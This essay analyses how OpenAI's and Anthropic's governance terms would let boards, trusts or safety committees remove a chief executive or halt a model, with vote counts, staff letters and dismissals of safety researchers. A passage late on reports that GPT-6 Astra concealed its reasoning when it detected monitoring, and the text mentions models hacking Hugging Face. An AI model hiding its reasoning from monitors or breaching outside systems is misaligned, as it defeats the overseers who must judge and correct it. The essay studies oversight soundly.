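A charter can settle who votes on a chief executive's job, who may replace those voters, and whether staff or investors have a formal way to stop them, but it cannot make employees accept a decision they oppose. OpenAI rewrote its terms in October 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own for the stock-market listing it completed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). No overseer has yet used either set of terms against a chief executive, so the best available test is to count the votes under each.

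### OpenAI's terms since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, Class N. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and only that board can decide to give them up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to create other shares that can vote on directors (except in acquisitions). The Ben & Jerry's directors had no clear veto of this kind when Unilever gave away the Israeli business.

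The Foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointing, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the Foundation's alone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's compliance, makes the same distinction as the memorandum, and its reading is that other shareholders can remove directors too.

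The memorandum sets no threshold for a shareholder vote to remove a director. When the reorganisation took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carried one vote and removal took a majority of all shares, employees and other investors would need Microsoft's support. They would also need it if removal took two-thirds of the shares not held by the Foundation, because they owned only 64% of those. Later share sales will have changed these figures. In any case, the Foundation would choose the replacement, who might be no friendlier to shareholders than the director they removed.

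Directors of most public benefit corporations must balance the company's mission against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's original proposal would at best have required them to balance the two. The stricter duty gives directors a strong defence if shareholders sue over a costly safety halt.

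It is less certain to protect the dismissal of a chief executive, because the board would first have to show that the dismissal was a safety matter. In 2023 OpenAI's board cited only a lack of candour, and WilmerHale later found that safety concerns had not caused the removal. If directors made the same decision today and explained it in the same words, shareholders could argue that the ordinary balancing duty applied.

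The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power: it can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that if the committee does not intervene, an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model.

The committee's independence depends on the Foundation's board, which gave the committee its powers in September 2024. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to those powers, but the memorandum does not require his consent. The board could therefore weaken the committee, though doing so might lead to a dispute with the state.

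### The two boards and the Foundation's money

The Foundation can supervise the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's board. Transformer noted that the two boards were almost identical at the time of the reorganisation. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

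The memorandum partly separates the Foundation's board from the company's. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information it gets. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on whose interests they serve.

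The Foundation itself could lose a lot of money from an override. At the $852 billion valuation of August 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. According to OpenAI, the Foundation also holds a warrant for significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. An override that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $22 billion it could have spent on charity. Its directors may not keep that money, but they could sincerely believe that losing it harmed the mission.

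Aprill also said that companies have to publish so little that it is hard to know how well they are governed. OpenAI has promised to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not yet published the first report when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026.

### Counting the votes at OpenAI

In this invented example, the company's board has seven members, including the chief executive. All seven also sit on the Foundation's board, along with two people who serve only there. Those two and three of the seven want to remove the chief executive on safety grounds. Most of the staff object.

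| Vote | For removal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 3 | 4 | Fails |
| Foundation board | 5 | 4 | Passes |
| Foundation board with one Foundation-only seat vacant | 4 | 4 | Fails |
| The same vote if the chief executive has to stay out | 4 | 3 | Passes |

The Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but after winning its own vote it can replace the four reluctant company directors with people willing to do so. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board cast the deciding votes. If the boards were identical, the three directors who favor dismissal would be outvoted on both. A vacancy can also keep the chief executive in office, because a tied vote normally changes nothing.

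Nobody else at OpenAI has a vote on the dismissal. The founders hold no special shares that could block it, and the staff have no formal say. Shareholders can remove directors, but that would at most delay the Foundation while it appointed new ones. The safety committee could not force the chief executive out, because its power covers only models and safeguards.

The legal position of an override at OpenAI is therefore strong, but it was strong in 2023 too. Staff could still leave, and investors could still refuse to put in new money or press for different terms. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure kept it from getting a good price on the stock market, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

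### How Anthropic divides the votes

Anthropic uses five classes of share to separate votes from profits. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the listing closed, describes the rights of each class. Zinner reports the board figures from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
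| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot elect any director against their wishes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that a majority of the founders controls the whole 50.1%. If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

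The founders may give up this control ten years after the listing, and it lapses automatically if fewer than three of them remain. According to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once this control ends the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, so they could also give directors who had made an unpopular safety decision time to defend it.

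The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose their colleagues by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's funds depend heavily on OpenAI's value. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

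Anthropic's terms do not include an explicit power like that of OpenAI's safety committee. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would probably have to do so through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, found that the charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice gives the trust time to act but does not let it veto the action.

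Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, both elected by the trust. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's directors also have to balance safety against shareholders' interests, while OpenAI's must disregard those interests. After the *Drakes Landing* ruling, Anthropic's directors would probably be safe from a lawsuit whichever way they voted.

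### Whether investors can still end the trust

The terms of Anthropic's investor removal clause have been hard to establish. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers explained that the shareholder majority needed to change the trust without its consent would increase as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, but they gave no percentages.

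*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that an unpublished agreement could easily leave the trust without practical power, even if the drafters did not intend to sabotage it. loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

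The listing documents appear to have kept a version of the clause. 凤凰网 reports that the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. But the report mentions the 85% vote only when describing what happens after the founders' control ends, so it is unclear whether shareholders could hold such a vote sooner.

If investors cannot, they may have to wait ten years or more. If they can, the threshold is very high, because anyone with more than 15% of the qualifying shares could block the vote alone. Many small shareholders in listed companies never vote. If the 85% refers to all qualifying shares and owners of only 80% take part, the proposal fails even if they all support it.

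The result also depends on who counts as an ordinary shareholder. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. If their non-voting Class N shares counted, together they could save the trust by not voting. If only Class A shares count, Amazon and Google have no say. But Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so each such sale would add possible voters.

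Fried and Reiter valued the clause because it might restrain trustees who went too far. On either reading of the timing, trustees have less reason to fear it now than when the company was private and a few large investors could have organised a vote among themselves. This makes an override safer from investors, but it also weakens the check that Fried and Reiter thought made Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's.

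### Counting the votes at Anthropic

To remove the chief executive on safety grounds, Anthropic's trustees have to act through the board. One of the five trustee seats is empty, and if the trustees decide by majority, three of the remaining four must agree.

The board also had a vacancy. The business ethicist Kingston notes that directors elected by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. During the vacancy, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had elected only three of the six in office.

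In the following count, the trust's directors are assumed to support removal unless stated otherwise, and the other three directors, including the chief executive, to oppose it. The count uses Delaware's default rules, which require more than half of the board's seats to be represented at a meeting and a majority of the directors present to vote in favour.

| Situation | For removal | Against | Result |
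|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | The chief executive goes |
| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | The chief executive stays |
| One trust seat vacant, and the chief executive leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | The chief executive goes |
| One trust seat vacant, and all three opponents stay away | 3 | 0 | No valid meeting |
| All seats filled, but one trust director sides with the chief executive | 3 | 4 | The chief executive stays |

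Who attends a meeting can therefore decide the outcome. If the chief executive stays in the room but abstains, three votes are not a majority of the six directors present. If the opponents boycott the meeting, the three remaining directors are too few to decide anything, although directors who stay away only to protect a colleague might be sued.

The pre-listing charter let the chief executive break ties except where he had a conflict of interest, as he plainly would in a vote on his own job. So even if the rule survived the listing, he could not use it to break a tie over his removal, though a tie would leave him in office anyway.

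The trust's obvious remedy is to fill its empty seat, but employees may get a vote on its choice. As 凤凰网 describes the rule, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a staff vote.

The trust thus controls three seats outright, the founders' votes control three, and the designated seat gives the trust its majority. If that seat is empty when the dispute begins, the committee can reject the trust's candidate and the employees, most of whom support the chief executive, can keep the candidate off the board. If the designated director sides with the chief executive, the employees can protect that director from removal. But if the designated director already agrees with the trust, the employees get no vote, because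 the rule does not cover the dismissal of a chief executive.

The founders could not dismiss the trust's directors in return. They could keep a dismissed chief executive on the board as one of the three directors they elect, so the new chief executive would answer partly to the old one. Investors could attempt the 85% vote, if that option is available to them yet. Employees could also walk out, which would not require any provision in the charter.

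### Arguments for and against the employee vote

The employee vote could make an override easier to defend. OpenAI's staff complained in 2023 that directors they had never chosen had decided the company's future without explaining why. If Anthropic's staff had approved one of the directors who later voted for a dismissal, they would find it harder to call the board illegitimate. The vote also gives trustees a reason to get to know the staff before a crisis. OpenAI's directors apparently did not know their staff well enough to predict a revolt.

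If the ballot is confidential, it may also measure opinion better than a public letter like the one at OpenAI, because employees could support the trust without their managers knowing. The founders would have no direct part in it, because they do not receive Class E shares.

But the people voting still have equity or loyalties at stake, and the public the trust exists to protect has no vote. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic appears to have built into its rules the kind of employee power that defeated OpenAI's board. Because Anthropic's staff could block a director without risking anything, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit, even a mild preference for the chief executive might be enough.

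The rule for starting a vote also favours management. Employees cannot call one, and the trust cannot ask for their support. The nominating committee decides whether to refuse the trust's choice, and its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to seat her.

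The rule could influence whom the trustees choose even if the committee never refuses anyone. Trustees who want to avoid a public refusal may offer the designated seat to someone management already likes. That director might be an excellent choice for ordinary business but also the most likely of the four to hesitate to remove the chief executive.

The rule probably makes a popular leader harder to remove and does little to make the removal more acceptable. Its benefits depend on the staff voting before a dispute, but the committee has the strongest reason to ask for a vote after one has begun. Anthropic could keep more of the benefit by holding a confidential staff vote each time the designated seat comes up, whether or not the committee objects.

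### What a stock-market listing changes for staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had reason to fear that they would get no cash for their shares if a single planned sale was cancelled. Employees of a listed company can sell their shares on any trading day, though they usually have to wait several months after the listing. Going public therefore gradually changes both why employees might resist an override and how easily they can leave.

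An employee might have 10,000 vested shares and 10,000 unvested shares. At $89 a share, close to Anthropic's price on the day the offering closed, each half is worth $890,000. If an override lowers the price by 30%, the employee loses $534,000, while a colleague who had already sold the vested half loses $267,000. The employee who sold nothing can still sell the vested shares for $623,000, whereas someone waiting for a cancelled tender offer gets nothing until another buyer appears.

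A listing therefore weakens the financial motive most for people who have sold shares and spread their savings elsewhere. It also makes the board less dependent on one group of investors, who could threaten to cancel a purchase as part of a campaign against the board.

But it strengthens the threat to resign. A departing employee keeps the vested shares and can sell them, so a competitor has to replace only the unvested ones, which would cost $623,000 after the fall in price. In 2023 Microsoft might have had to replace vested equity too, because OpenAI's staff could not easily sell it. Employees with savings can also afford to leave without another job, out of loyalty to a dismissed leader or disgust at how the board behaved.

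Staff, journalists and directors would see from the share price within minutes what investors thought of an override, long before anyone could know whether it had made the company safer. A sharp fall could frighten people who had no view on the chief executive, while a small one might calm them. OpenAI's board had no comparable way to show in 2023 that the company had kept its value.

Listed companies in the United States must also disclose a chief executive's departure within four business days, and shareholders may sue them over misleading statements. Their lawyers are therefore likely to recommend a short announcement with few details. Saying too little was one of the OpenAI board's worst problems, and it could happen again unless the directors have gathered evidence they are prepared to publish.

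A listing probably makes employees less likely to revolt over money but makes it easier for them to walk out over loyalty or principle. No listed AI company has yet gone through such a dispute. An overseer would be in the strongest position if employees had been free to sell their shares for some time and no competitor was ready to hire them as a group.

### Which clauses would have helped in 2023

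The directors who dismissed Sam Altman already had enough votes, and nobody had the legal power to replace them, so a firmer right to appoint the company's directors would only have strengthened control they already had. The duty to consider only the mission on safety matters would not have made much difference either, since no shareholder lawsuit forced them to reinstate him.

A power to halt releases might have helped more, because it would have given the board a less drastic option than dismissal. A committee like today's could have held back GPT-4 Turbo, for example, until it knew whether the model needed a safety review. Employees might have resented the delay, but they would have kept their leader and most of the value of their equity. If Altman had then defied the committee, the directors could have told the staff exactly what he had refused to do.

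The committee can halt only what it knows about. Its chair now receives whatever the company's board receives, but that access is of little use if the board itself is uninformed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the board at the time learned of it from Twitter.

A less prominent clause might have helped the directors more. The memorandum provides for an agreement under which the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. With that right, the directors could have questioned the people named in Ilya Sutskever's memo and checked its claims about safety reviews. Instead, they relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati. But questioning employees might also have alerted Altman, so the right would have been most useful if the directors had exercised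 it routinely for years.

Anthropic's separation of trustees from directors might have changed the bargaining at OpenAI, where directors negotiated over their own successors while employees demanded that they resign. If a separate trust had held the power to appoint directors, the board could have left without giving Altman's side a say in who replaced them. The employees would probably have turned to the trustees next, but trustees who had not taken part in the dismissal might have seemed more neutral.

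The three vacant seats on OpenAI's board helped the directors who voted to remove Altman, because the vacancies left him with too few allies to stop the vote. At Anthropic, a vacancy among the trust's directors works against the trust. The trust can protect itself by filling its seats promptly, before any quarrel with management, while the nominating committee has less reason to object.

None of this would have prevented Microsoft from offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has kept its largest partners from voting on its directors, but they have other ways to influence it. Zinner writes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but notes that this does not show any supplier has used the contracts to apply pressure. Google, one of those partners, develops its own AI models. Its Class N shares give it no vote on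 Anthropic's chief executive, but they do not prevent it from offering jobs to employees who want to leave with that chief executive.

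## Whether staff can support a halt instead of resisting it

Employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but AI company employees, many of them with equity, have also campaigned for more caution. An overseer that wanted to stop a dangerous product might find allies among them. But their largest campaign had management's support, so it is weak evidence that they would back a halt that management opposed.

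### What staff letters asked for and what they cost

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They noted that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

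The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they "don't want a pause". Their request is also compatible with protecting their equity, because if every company slows down together, none can take customers from a competitor that waits. An employee could sincerely sign the statement and still resist a board that halted only their own company's model.

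Signing carried little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. In a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI itself said that the world might one day need to slow AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. That is only about a tenth of the company's staff, compared with more than 90% for the 2023 letter. Employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement, but their jobs did not depend on it.

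Signing earlier letters was riskier. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked for protection for people who speak out about AI's dangers. OpenAI had only recently said it would release former employees from exit agreements that penalised criticism. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to FinGaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

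It is hard to trace any change to that letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI had announced a hotline that March and, according to VentureBeat, the committee a week before the letter.

In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the defence department anyway.

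A 2025 letter from former OpenAI employees and others may have had more influence because it went to public officials who had the power to act. The signatories opposed the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and several also joined a court brief against it, Fortune reported. OpenAI dropped the plan that May, but the attorneys general were already reviewing it, so the letter may not have been decisive.

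*Pacing the Frontier* has had no clear result yet either. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed this to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman backed him. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* himself, so staff may not have needed to persuade him.

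### Who ordered the halts that lasted

OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks after the breach, including some for its next major model, Astra, to strengthen its security. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

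On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain is part of management, which decides on releases unless the committee intervenes, so management probably made this decision itself.

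In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations could use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so Anthropic had grounds for caution. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. It announced the April restriction as a company decision, and the role of its board or trust is unclear.

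In both cases, the leaders whom staff might have rallied behind announced the restraint themselves, so employees had nobody to defend against an overseer. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if an overseer stopped a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

The US government has restrained AI companies from outside. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Employees could not have avoided the government's authority by moving to another American company. Soon afterwards, more than a thousand employees asked the government to do more. This gives some support to the view that public authority can keep a halt in place, although these restrictions were temporary and, in Nolan's description, came with few rules and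 little transparency.

Staff have also helped stop a product. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT after employees and investors raised safety concerns, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The mode's age checks made too many errors, and advisers warned that it could become a "suicide coach". Because investors objected too, employees did not have to choose between safety and the value of their shares.

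KFGO, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had already dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed the feature. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

### Whether the Safety and Security Committee has used its power

There is no publicly documented case of the Safety and Security Committee halting a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an Associated Press interview carried by UNB that the committee considered "the entire spectrum of safety", which includes harm to users' mental health and the design of weapons.

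In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the agents' breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would be better evidence of the committee's practical control than its written powers are.

The committee could be strong even though it has no known halt. It may have objected to GPT-6.1 Astra in private, and a chief executive who expects a halt has good reason to shelve the model before the committee acts. But the public record would look the same if the committee had never objected to anything.

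The release of GPT-6 Astra gives more reason for doubt. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. The committee had the power to halt the model, but OpenAI released it. The committee's members may have judged the safeguards adequate, or they may have lacked the information or the will to intervene.

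### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo, OpenAI praised their work and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not directly answer when asked which policies the researchers had broken.

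The researchers deny misconduct, and each gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), he says that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job.
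- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. She says she had asked for the access to end, and that she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believes OpenAI put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

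In their letter, they also deny being the source of a press leak about less monitorable models and mention a rumour about a shared memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. According to Bot Mutiny, no outside review has tested either side's account. All three had publicly called for slower development or raised safety concerns in September, but support for a slowdown cannot by itself explain the dismissals, because Pachocki and Chen had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

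OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share. A company will be less willing to let in outside evaluators if employees give them information without permission. But staff can follow rules about sharing only if they know what the rules are, and the researchers say that policies were still taking shape during the Hugging Face investigation.

### What dismissals do to an overseer's information

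Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could reduce what the committee hears. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid even contact that OpenAI would have allowed. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and an overseer would need to understand that before deciding whether to halt one.

Employees may also worry about going to the overseer directly. Zvi recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the 2023 letter, says he received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AI's risks. Both accounts come from former employees, but they predate the 2026 dismissals by about two years.

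To see how much fear could matter, suppose several researchers know about a hazard and each independently decides whether to tell the committee.

| Chance that each person speaks | Committee hears if ten people know | Committee hears if two people know |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 51% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% |

Fear does the most damage when few people know about a danger, which is likely when the danger is newly discovered. The real effect could be worse than in these invented figures, because a public dismissal frightens everyone at once, so their decisions are no longer independent.

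The committee could rely less on volunteers by interviewing researchers regularly, so that talking to it would not mark anyone out as a critic. It could also ask to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently given it information. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help, but the committee would not learn from them what it was missing.

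### How a halt differs from a removal

A halt usually threatens less of an employee's wealth than removing the chief executive does. In a hypothetical example, an employee has $2 million in equity.

| Decision | Effect on the equity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A two-month delay to an upgrade | Falls by 2% | $40,000 |
| Removal of the chief executive | A 25% chance of becoming worthless | $500,000 |
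| An indefinite halt to the company's main product | Falls by 40% | $800,000 |

The employee has much less reason to resist the delay than the removal, but more reason to resist the indefinite halt. So an overseer cannot assume staff will accept a decision just because it concerns a product.

Staff had less to lose from OpenAI's halts in 2026 than from Altman's removal in 2023, which put a planned share sale in doubt within a day. In 2026, OpenAI bought employees' shares in August despite that month's pauses. On 26 October, four weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it published safety results for a related model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

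Competition makes a long halt harder for staff to support. When OpenAI paused some model work in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's employees could tolerate a pause of a few weeks more easily than a year in which customers and colleagues moved to Anthropic.

A dismissed leader can also organise support in ways that a shelved model cannot. Altman could negotiate, speak to employees and plan a new company. The team that built a shelved model may be disappointed, but its members keep their jobs and can work on fixing the fault. Familiar managers also stay in charge during a halt, and similar continuity may have helped keep Market Basket's staff at work in 2025.

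A halt is also often easier to justify than a dismissal, because the overseer can point to a failed test and say what result would allow a release. But OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was almost as brief as its board's explanation for dismissing Altman. Employees may have seen more detailed results internally, or they may have needed less persuasion because their own leaders made the decision and they lost little by it.

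These differences make a staff revolt less likely, but people other than staff can still overturn a halt. The Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales of a product rather than remove a person, and Unilever undid their decision with almost no help from staff.

A halt also leaves the chief executive in place. If the overseer's complaint is that the chief executive misleads it about safety, stopping one model does not solve the problem. The same person still controls budgets, promotions and much of the information the overseer will need to judge the next model.
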